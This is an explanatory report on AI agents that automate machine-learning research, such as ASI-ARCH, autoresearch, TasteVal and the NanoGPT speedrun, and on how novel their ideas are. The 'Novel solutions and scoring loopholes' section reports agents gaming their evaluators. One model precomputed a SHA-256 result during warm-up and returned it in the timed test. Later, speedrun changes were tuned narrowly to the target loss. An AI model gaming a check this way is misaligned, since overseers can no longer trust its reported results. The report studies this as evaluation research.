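| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44% | 45.19% | 51.61% |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62% | 44.63% | 51.48% |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74% | 44.93% | 51.11% |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2. The weakest of the five finalists did worse than Mamba2.

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, named after the paper's original title, asked whether a search that picks designs by their benchmark scores would overfit to those benchmarks. The table suggests it did to some extent. FusionGatedFIRNet led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the benchmarks that guided the search but by only 0.25 on the new ones. Across all five designs, the average lead fell from 0.77 to 0.29.

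Differences this small are also fragile. Gated DeltaNet was designed to improve on DeltaNet but scored below it, mostly because of a single benchmark of yes-or-no questions. That benchmark lowered its 14-test average by 0.47 points, more than Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet. The improvement looks more solid in perplexity, which is a smoother measure. On Wikipedia text, FusionGatedFIRNet scored 15.77, against 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2.

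The new designs also need more computation. In training they processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the time the new designs took. Linear attention is meant to save computation, so a comparison at equal training time would have been fairer and might have removed much of the new designs' lead.

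### What the best designs consist of

The best designs surround DeltaNet's memory with parallel paths, some for nearby words and some for distant ones, and add gates that control how much each path contributes. PathGateFusionNet first splits the weight between copying its input and processing the context, then divides the context share among three branches. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate, so the local and distant paths can both be fully open. With a softmax, the shares must add up to one, so raising one path's share lowers the share left for the others.

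Gates, routers and short convolutions were all familiar by 2025, so these designs count as composed, or at most modified. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas came from:

| Source of ideas | All 1,773 designs | Best 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Human literature | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| New ideas from the model | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The best designs drew more on earlier experiments and less on original ideas than the rest did. They also rarely used exotic parts such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. The labels came from a language model and are a rough guide, but they agree with what the designs look like.

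Some of the findings did carry over to other architectures. The system derived rules about routing, gating and stability from patterns in the best 105 designs, then applied them to three other families of linear models, each with 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points in GLA, whose structure is close to DeltaNet's, but by only 0.35 in Mamba2 and 0.14 in HGRN2.

### Genesys and the ladder of scales

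Cheng and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built Genesys to find an alternative to the standard Transformer block, the unit that a language model repeats at every layer. Genesys started with a library of 297 papers and a set of known blocks, including those of GPT, Mamba2 and RWKV6.

Genesys represents each block as a tree of smaller units, such as an attention unit and a feed-forward unit. One agent proposes to replace a unit, mix units from two blocks or write a new block from scratch. A second agent reviews the proposal as a hostile referee would, compares it with earlier ones and scores it. If the score is high enough, other agents write the code one unit at a time. An automatic checker tests each unit, for example to make sure that no word can draw on later words. Writing the code this way raised the rate of successful designs by about 86 percentage points compared with asking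 a model for the complete code.

To save compute, Genesys uses a ladder of scales, training many designs with 14 million parameters and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million. This makes the search less likely to choose a design that only works at small sizes, but a design that does poorly at 14 million parameters is still unlikely to be tested at 350 million, even if it would excel there.

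Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. The best outperformed GPT-2, Mamba2 and other known designs on six of nine common benchmarks. That is a modest result for the best of a thousand designs, because a design would win at least six of nine tests against one equally good rival by luck about a quarter of the time. Beating several rivals at once is harder, but training so many designs made it more likely that one would do so by luck.

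### Agents that write the search space

In AgentNAS, Jeong and colleagues have a language model build the search space. The model first examines the data and proposes up to eight complete networks per round, with training recipes. It then turns up to 20 parts of the best network into slots, with up to eight alternatives for each. Finally, the evolutionary method behind AmoebaNet searches for the best combination.

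Twenty slots with eight options each give about 10^18 combinations. In a preliminary test, Jeong and colleagues made every operation a slot, which gave about 10^90 combinations, far too many to search. The language model therefore helps in the second phase mainly by leaving out nearly all possible designs, as experts do when they build a search space.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, from classifying pictures to predicting the outcome of chess games, and it had the best result on 11 of them. On seven tasks, they did not tell the model what the data represented. The model could inspect the data but worked out the subject only for the chess games. The first phase alone beat the best published result on ten tasks, but the model's proposals soon stopped improving. The conventional search then improved the results on most tasks. It cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7% on a set of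 images projected onto a sphere, but brought no benefit on two other tasks. Most of the comparisons are with networks from earlier benchmark papers, each result comes from a single run, and every candidate had to fit on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory.

EvoTreeNAD, the system from Yu and colleagues that starts with neither a network nor a search space, focuses instead on choosing which of many earlier designs to develop further. It keeps every design in a family tree and rates each one by the average score of the best fraction of its family, which includes the design and all its descendants. Suppose that fraction is a fifth and two families have ten members each. The first family's two best scores are 0.90 and 0.70, and the second's are 0.86 and 0.85. A greedy search would choose the first family for its 0.90. Because one high score could be luck, EvoTreeNAD chooses the second,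 which has an average of 0.855 compared with 0.80 for the first.

In tests on CIFAR-10, this rule worked better than always continuing from the best design. The final networks had an error of 2.05%, lower than the earlier automated methods in the comparison, and also beat the listed rivals on six sets of medical images. But Yang and colleagues had already reached 1.85% with a random design from the DARTS space and elaborate training. EvoTreeNAD's results are therefore good evidence for its way of choosing parents, but only weakly suggest that it found a better architecture.

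### Ten weeks with one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin were more interested in the agent's behaviour than in its network. They asked it to improve an image network that could use attention only between channels, the features it calculates for the whole picture, and not between parts of the picture (spatial attention). Most standard tricks for vision Transformers don't apply to such a network, so the agent could not simply follow a known recipe.

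The agent tested about 100 hypotheses and used some 2,400 GPU-hours. One early hypothesis accounted for about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. The agent then tested dozens more with little progress. It recovered when the researchers gave it access to the literature and let it change the code. They changed several things at once, so which change mattered is unknown. The final network was strong for its size on small datasets and usable on ImageNet, but below the state of the art.

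Most of the agent's ideas were small, which Safdar and Saadeldin attribute mainly to the rule that it undo any change without an immediate benefit. If one change lowers accuracy by half a point and a second does nothing, the agent rejects both and never discovers that together they raise accuracy by two points. The researchers also noticed that the agent became more cautious after bold ideas failed and that it relied on papers it already knew.

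People set the direction more than the word "autonomous" suggests. When progress stalled, they told the agent to prioritize structural ideas over adjusting settings. Before the last phase, they required bold hypotheses and listed five possible directions, and the agent then tried versions of all five. On its own, it rediscovered several well-known results and overturned one standard design choice that did not suit channel attention. This was one run of one agent on one problem, so it can't show how often other agents would behave the same way.

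### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known case of an agent improving a training recipe, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), is much simpler. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and neither the agent nor the user changes it. The second contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain English. Each experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, so an agent can run about 100 experiments overnight. The score is the model's loss on held-out text.

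Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, used a private version of this setup on his own *nanochat* (2025), a compact program for training a language model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2. Training with nanochat took about two hours and $48, compared with 168 hours and about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20.

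The agent had worked on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied the changes to a 24-layer model, training time fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, which is a compute multiplier of about 1.12 if the hardware ran equally fast. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records five identical runs with the new recipe. Their average score was well above the GPT-2 target, so the gain wasn't just luck from picking the best of 700 noisy five-minute tests.

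Only days earlier, a human contributor had saved more time by proposing a different training dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours (27%). The agent could not have made this change in the public version of autoresearch, because the dataset is in the file it may not edit.

gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, a secondhand summary of Karpathy's posts, lists some of the changes. The agent added a missing multiplier that had left attention too spread out, and regularised some parameters that had no regularisation. It adjusted a limit on how far some layers could look back, which Karpathy had forgotten to tune. It also improved Adam's settings, the weight-decay schedule and the starting weights. On the four-grade scale, nearly all of this counts as tuned. Karpathy agreed that it was not ground-breaking research, but he was surprised that a first attempt found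 so much in a program he had already tuned by hand.

Critics replied that this was AutoML under a new name. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up. A conventional search could have found better optimizer settings, probably with less computation, but it could have added the missing multiplier only if someone had already included it in the search space.

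In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the public speed contest that produced Muon, and the time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The agent made more structural changes now that it had human inventions to copy. It added an extra skip connection and a gate that mixes some of the previous word's information into the next word. People had already used both in the contest.

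A participant in the online discussion *Any human endeavor that can be objectively verified in some environment* said the models seemed "cagy" about open-ended problems and unwilling to pursue a research direction creatively. The participant attributed the lack of novel research half to the models' abilities and half to how people use them. A separate "chief scientist" agent, which reviewed the results and wrote long lists of experiments for other agents to run, had shown some early success.

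### How far the results have been scaled

People set the goal for every one of these systems and decided how to measure success. The systems differ in where they started and in how large their published tests were:

| System | Starting design | Evaluator | Largest published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | A small program; none in the second version | Automatic reviewer, then workshop reviewers | Small experiments |
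| ASI-ARCH | DeltaNet | Loss, benchmarks and a language-model judge | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Genesys | Known language-model blocks | Benchmark accuracy | 350 million parameters |
| AgentNAS | None | Validation score after 30% of full training | Networks for one small GPU |
| EvoTreeNAD | None | Validation score after short training, with a bonus for small size | CIFAR and medical images |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's agent | A weak channel-attention network | Accuracy compared with the best so far | ImageNet |
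| autoresearch | Karpathy's tuned Transformer | Loss after five minutes | A GPT-2-level model with 24 layers |

Even the largest of these tests was small. Training one of ASI-ARCH's finalists took about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took more than a thousand times as many.

Karpathy expects every leading AI company to run this kind of research, with groups of agents tuning small models and then testing the most promising ideas on larger ones. He joined Anthropic later in 2026 to build a team that uses its Claude models to speed up research on pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. Leading models may therefore already contain changes that agents found, but the companies publish too little about their training recipes for outsiders to check.

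## Controlled studies of how new the agents' ideas are

The agents that redesigned networks and training recipes mostly combined known parts, but their developers did not test whether people would have been more original on the same problems. Five studies from July to October 2026 come closer to such a test. Three of them used tasks with a numerical score and then graded the novelty of the results. The other two used research questions without a score and compared the agents' work with papers written by people.

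### Experiment design against human experts

TasteVal separates having ideas from writing code. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, spread over at most 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks and keep the details secret so that solutions don't leak into training data. They published one example task, which is not part of the test. In it, the agent tries to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The network and training script are fixed, and the score is the trained model's average loss across the languages.

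For comparison, they recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same chip, time limits and coding agent as the models, but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

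The main measure is each model's compute multiplier relative to the best expert, calculated at the weaker attempt's final score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The lead in final quality was much smaller. Opus 5.5 improved on a simple starting solution's score 1.14 times as much as the best expert did. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final improvement has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The models have mainly become better at reaching a good solution with few experiments.

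The agents were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

The tasks also come with a clear score, which much frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts in the baseline could see their scores.

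### No inventions in 540 submissions

To grade novelty, Jaffe and Sherburn sampled 30 final submissions from each of 18 models, drawn equally from each model's weak, middling and strong runs. Another language model, Claude Fable 5.0, searched the literature for up to 100 turns per submission and assigned one of the four grades. It labelled none of the 540 submissions as invented.

They also labelled about 1,600 individual experiments from the most efficient tenth of runs, including ones that failed or that the system blocked, because a failed invention would never become a final submission. None of these experiments counted as an invention either.

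More efficient runs used somewhat newer methods. Most submissions from runs less than half as efficient as the expert baseline were tuned recipes, while most from runs above that point were composed designs. Modified designs were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model.

The human submissions had similar grades under the same labelling, with 20% tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented. Jaffe and Sherburn give only the percentages, which fit 25 submissions exactly (5, 18 and 2), although elsewhere they count 24 human runs.

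How much a count of zero can show depends on the number of cases. If each case has an independent chance p of being an invention, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, use the same formula in a different test of AI discoveries. They give fresh agents the information an earlier agent started with, but not its experimental results, and count how many match its score. In two of their audits, none of 96 fresh agents did, so at 99% confidence a fresh agent's chance of success was below 4.7%.

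Applied to TasteVal, the formula gives very different limits depending on what counts as an independent case:

| Cases | Number | Highest invention rate consistent with zero (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled AI submissions | 540 | 0.55% |
| Pairs of one model and one task | 142 | 2.1% |
| Submissions from the four models above the expert baseline | 120 | 2.5% |
| Human submissions | 25 (or 24) | 11.3% (or 11.7%) |
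| Tasks | 8 | 31% |

The 0.55% limit is too low because the submissions are not independent. A model that attempts the same task several times tends to produce similar ideas, and if a task leaves little room for invention, every attempt at it will fall short. Most of the 540 submissions also come from models less efficient than the experts. For the best current models, a limit of 2% to 3% is more reasonable, and it applies only to tasks like these eight.

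The human sample is too small to show that experts are more inventive than agents. If experts invented something in 5% of attempts, 25 attempts would still produce no inventions 28% of the time. Even at a rate of 10%, that would happen 7% of the time. TasteVal does show that agents rarely invent anything under these conditions.

Using the same labeller for both groups makes the comparison fairer, but the standard for novelty may still be too strict. A language model with time for dozens of searches can find a precedent for almost any component, and Liu and colleagues found that strict checkers also reject ideas that people go on to publish. Even the Transformer might be labelled as only composed or modified, so the absence of inventions does not by itself rule out an important design.

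A major discovery could also have shown in the scores, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best possible result is far better than what an expert achieves. No model's average result came close to suggesting one. They also report that the strongest submissions contained no novel ideas or unexpected borrowings from other fields.

The rules did not reward originality, however. Combining known methods is a sensible way to maximise a score with one chip and 40 hours, and the experts did so as well. Computing power was not obviously the obstacle to new ideas. By a rough estimate, 40 hours on an H100 provides about 6 × 10^19 operations, more than the 2.3 × 10^19 that Vaswani and colleagues reported for training their larger Transformer, though their figure excludes the trials that led to the finished model.

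### Novel solutions and scoring loopholes

A study with looser criteria found a few novel solutions. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, with three attempts at each and 2 to 12 hours per attempt. Each task starts from a correct but deliberately poor solution, which the agent improves while an automatic checker scores it against an expert's version. The researchers then examined each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all.

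Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into eight categories using each one's code changes, history and experiment notes. The researchers reviewed every solution it marked as novel and kept the label only if the central idea clearly went beyond established approaches to the task.

| Category | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques stacked together | 111 | 44.0% |
| Exploits of the scoring | 16 | 6.3% |
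| Novel approach | 3 | 1.2% |
| The five other categories | 122 | 48.4% |

All three novel solutions used familiar components in ways that standard approaches would not suggest:

- GLM-5.2 designed a logic circuit that compares numbers without any spare working bits.
- Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion, shifting the current frame accordingly and then correcting the errors.
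- LongCat-2.0 noticed that a few bits in a network's normalisation layers form a bottleneck for the whole network.

Li and colleagues attributed the novelty to the insight about each task and found no new technical building block. On the four-grade scale, these solutions would probably count as composed or modified, so they don't contradict the zero in TasteVal. The count of three in 252 is also imprecise. If the cases are independent, it is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 3.4%.

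The manual review could only lower the count of novel solutions, because it removed those the language model had wrongly labeled novel but could not recover any the model had missed. Li and colleagues also graded only the agents' solutions, so nobody knows how many expert solutions would have passed the same review.

The tasks provide little evidence about whether agents can invent new kinds of AI. Only seven of the 36 tasks involve developing a model, and these account for 49 of the 252 solutions. The rest involve speeding up software, solving puzzles or writing fast code for graphics chips. A good engineer would often start such tasks by combining known optimisations.

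Exploits outnumbered novel approaches by more than five to one, and GPT-5.5 produced half of them. Another exploit appeared in a separate experiment in the same study, which tested whether agents can reuse lessons from earlier tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a short fingerprint. It computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored result during the timed test. The score rose sharply, but the function ran no faster. An unusual solution with a high score can therefore indicate a fault in the evaluator, and anyone counting novel approaches needs to check for this.

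### Asking for novelty

The agents' goals could partly explain the low novelty in these studies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in a small experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and separate benchmarks measured the improvement.

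For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals, covering seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had to submit their proposals without running them or seeing any results, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150.

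On two of the problems, a language-model judge scored the novelty of the ideas. Chen and colleagues then ran two more agents that could use a method only if the judge considered it new enough:

| Problem | Human ideas | Agents' best method | Agents' best method with the novelty requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

Without the requirement, the judge found the agents' winning methods about as new as the human ideas. When the requirement was added, the novelty scores rose by more than 20 points, and the methods did at least as well on the benchmarks that guided the search. In longer simulated conversations, however, the more novel method was much better at reducing power seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy.

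So agents can move further from standard methods when the rules require it, but the size of the rise in novelty scores is hard to interpret. A language model both screened the methods and scored their novelty, and an agent that revises its proposals until a judge accepts them may learn what that judge rates as new. The experiment also covers only two problems.

When agents chose freely, they mostly kept to one approach per problem. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer good answers over bad ones. During a search, the range of ideas stayed flat or narrowed slightly while the scores kept rising.

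People sometimes had the same ideas as the agents. For deception, the core idea of both the best human proposal and the best agent method was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Chen and colleagues also started 30 searches from human proposals, and these did no better than 30 searches in which the agents chose their own direction. On problems of this kind, the human proposals don't seem to have contained anything important that the agents' own ideas lacked.

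### Research questions without a score

Much research has no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without access to the paper, and one or two of the paper's authors reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

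One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unexpected kinds of data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional funds for computing and full web access.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Table-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
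| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents had more trouble pursuing their initial ideas than coming up with them. Originality was the personas paper's highest score, and the reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But the agents abandoned these hypotheses too easily. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. A reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

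The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, some of which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different idea. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Opus 4.8 had come close to the expert baseline in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84. The contrast suggests that skill at improving a known score does not fully carry over to choosing what to test and recognising when a line of work has failed. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two studies differ in their tasks, tools and definitions of success.

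Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some members of the core team are also known to doubt that imminent self-improvement will lead to runaway superintelligence. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that this view could have influenced the work and say they would like people who disagree with it to join future studies.

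Kirgis and colleagues tried to limit these problems. They surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They also released the reviews and repeated the table-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The new agent had nearly all the same weaknesses, but it found real data, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial data.

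The study had no human control group. The original authors spent much longer than six days on their papers, so a person with the same deadline might also have failed. The agents also had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

### Rediscovering what people found

A more favourable result comes from Station, a simulated research community in which six agents based on different models choose their own research directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) added two features to stop the agents drifting towards easy questions. A supervising agent holds the others to their research proposals, and a regular prompt makes them consider whether human researchers would find their work important.

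Du and Chung took the research questions from three papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation. They withheld the findings, disabled web access and split each paper's results into 10 to 12 parts. GPT-5.5 then judged how many of those parts appeared in the agents' reports with supporting evidence. Other systems received the same questions and a similar amount of time for experiments:

| Research question | Station | Codex, with several agents | AI Scientist, second version |
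|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The ranges for the AI Scientist cover three language models. On the planning question, removing Station's two new features lowered its result from 75.8% to 57.9%. How the agents are organised therefore matters a great deal, and a failure in one setup, such as the shadow evaluations, does not show what the same models could do in another.

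GPT-5.5 was both a participant and the grader, although a blinded expert's assessments closely matched its own. Chung is also a co-author of the planning paper. That paper dates from 2025, so the models could have learned about it in training. But Codex, which also ran on GPT-5.5, recovered very little of it, so memory alone is unlikely to explain Station's result.

Rediscovery shows that, without a score to follow, agents can reach results that experts valued. The agents did best at finding basic patterns and worst at building on them. In the planning task, they found the game-playing agent's internal representations but missed that it plans both forwards from the present and backwards from the goal.

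Their other ideas were less impressive. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. This is one person's judgment, and an author may undervalue directions the original team did not take.

Du and Chung also gave Station two questions that had no paper to match. One was about subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, through training data that seems unrelated, such as lists of numbers. The agents found that the effect first grows and then shrinks as the number of adjustable weights increases. A human team had independently reported the same pattern after the models' knowledge cutoff. The agents then found that training only the network's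 early layers restores the effect where it had disappeared, and Du and Chung believe this finding is new.

On the second question, the agents found that halving part of the output of a vision model's last two layers made it misread images less often, raising its correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. A later test on a larger set of images confirmed the improvement. Another human team had reached a similar method at about the same time. Du and Chung ran each question once and picked the interesting findings by hand, so the results don't show how often agents make such findings. The findings explain or adjust existing models, and none introduces a new architecture or learning algorithm.

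## The public record of algorithmic progress, human and automated

The controlled studies compared agents with a few dozen people over hours or days. Public contests offer a longer comparison. In a speedrun, contributors try to reach a fixed result in the least time and publish their code, and each new record builds on the last. People had worked on these contests for months or years before agents began to set records, so the agents' progress can be compared with theirs.

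### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented contest started from a program that Karpathy released in 2024. It trained a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, turned this into a competition. The chips, dataset and target loss are fixed, and contestants may change the architecture, optimizer, settings and low-level code.

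Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account from October 2025, describes a fast fall to three minutes by January 2025, a stall until July, and a further drop to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Many of the ideas behind that last drop had appeared only in the contest's code.

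In April 2026 METR went through all 77 records with the help of a coding agent and labelled each one by the origin and depth of its main idea. As with the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the shares come from logarithms:

share = ln(factor) / ln(product of all factors)

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Share of the gain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 | 55% | A newer library for computing attention |
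| Adapted | 3.0 | 32% | Skip connections in a pattern borrowed from an image network |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 | 14% | Muon |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The split by depth is more uneven. Shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of about 21, or 89% of the logarithmic gain. The deep ideas and the one breakthrough account for the remaining factor of only about 1.5. One record cut the time by about 30%, mainly by moving to a newly released attention library.

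New ideas still matter. Somebody had to invent even the imported techniques, which contestants could then adopt with little effort. The first 20 records mostly applied published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. From January 2025 to March 2026, a third of the records came from inventions, including a form of attention with no clear precedent. METR later estimated, very roughly, that an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speed-up as an imported one.

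Even strong human contributors get most of their gains from known methods, and invent new ones when those run short. A search that only recombines existing techniques can therefore produce a lot of measurable progress, at least until it has used up the published ones.

### Muon, from a small contest to very large models

Muon was the contest's third record and the only one METR graded a breakthrough. Unlike Adam, it works on the whole matrix of momentum values for a layer. This matrix acts more strongly in some directions than in others, as measured by its singular values. Without correction, a few strong directions dominate the update. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal.

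Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix X so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeats a formula that needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly:

X ← a·X + b·(X·Xᵀ)·X + c·(X·Xᵀ)²·X

With the usual constants, a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, each round changes a singular value s to a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. Over five rounds, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.82, 0.95, 0.75, 1.05 and 0.68, while a value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The first value starts nine times as large as the second, and they finish within 5% of each other. They never settle at exactly 1, but approximate equality is good enough for training.

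Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the model in the contest, were later trained with Muon. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over a well-tuned AdamW shrinks as models grow, so its wide adoption doesn't prove that it saves much compute at that scale. Still, frontier models adopted a method that had been tested on a 124-million-parameter model. Small proxy tasks can therefore lead to important finds, and agents can run the same tests.

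### Four records credited to agents

By April 2026, four of the records named an AI system alongside a human contributor:

| Record | System | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Faster training across several chips; gates on skip connections |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one kernel |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access in a kernel |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate; shorter texts early in training |

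METR graded all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. Station, Du and Chung's simulated research community, also found that the compiled code was ignoring one of the settings without warning, a bug that people had missed for months.

Four cases are too few to establish that agents have shallower ideas than people. METR points out that the agents' records look much like recent human ones picked at random. If roughly a third of recent records are inventions and agents invent at the same rate, a set of four agent records would include no inventions about 20% of the time. Nobody has published how much compute the agents used, how closely people directed them, or how many of their attempts failed.

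In June 2026, an agent from the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 seconds, according to besthub.dev's *Recursive AI's First Results*, or to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026). Either way, the cut is about 3%, which is less than 1% of the total speedup since the contest began, measured on a log scale. Most late records are improvements of about this size, whether people or agents set them.

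### What $10,000 buys

METR has also run agents on the speedrun itself, which shows failures as well as successes. It first estimated, from interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's analysis of the submissions, that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% of speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went on ideas that failed.

Six models then started from record 78, each with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4%.

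METR estimated that an agent and a person would do equally well on a budget of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. On smaller budgets, the agent would do better. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs only $1,000 in human work, the break-even budgets fall below $200.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas acceptable but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a faster method of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step. Most of the rejected changes were fitted so closely to the target loss of 3.28 that a person training a different model could not use them. One such change froze part of the network once the loss came within 0.001 of the target.

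The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human estimate covers only labour, while 70% to 90% of the agents' spending went on experiments. METR thinks its setup wasted much of that money. Newer models are also much better at this kind of work.

### The optimizer track

The improvement between models is clearest on a separate track of the contest, which fixes the architecture and data and counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the starting weights and the associated settings, so the track directly tests whether agents can find an optimizer like Muon.

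*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of work in May by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents trained about 10,000 models and used about 14,000 chip-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

The winning recipe relied on human inventions. Its main parts were SOAP and Contra-Muon, a Muon variant that another contestant had just published. Opus 4.7 found Contra-Muon only because it fetched the latest proposals after the researchers restarted it. In one phase, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect concluded that agents were very good at tuning and at combining methods but needed new human records to keep going.

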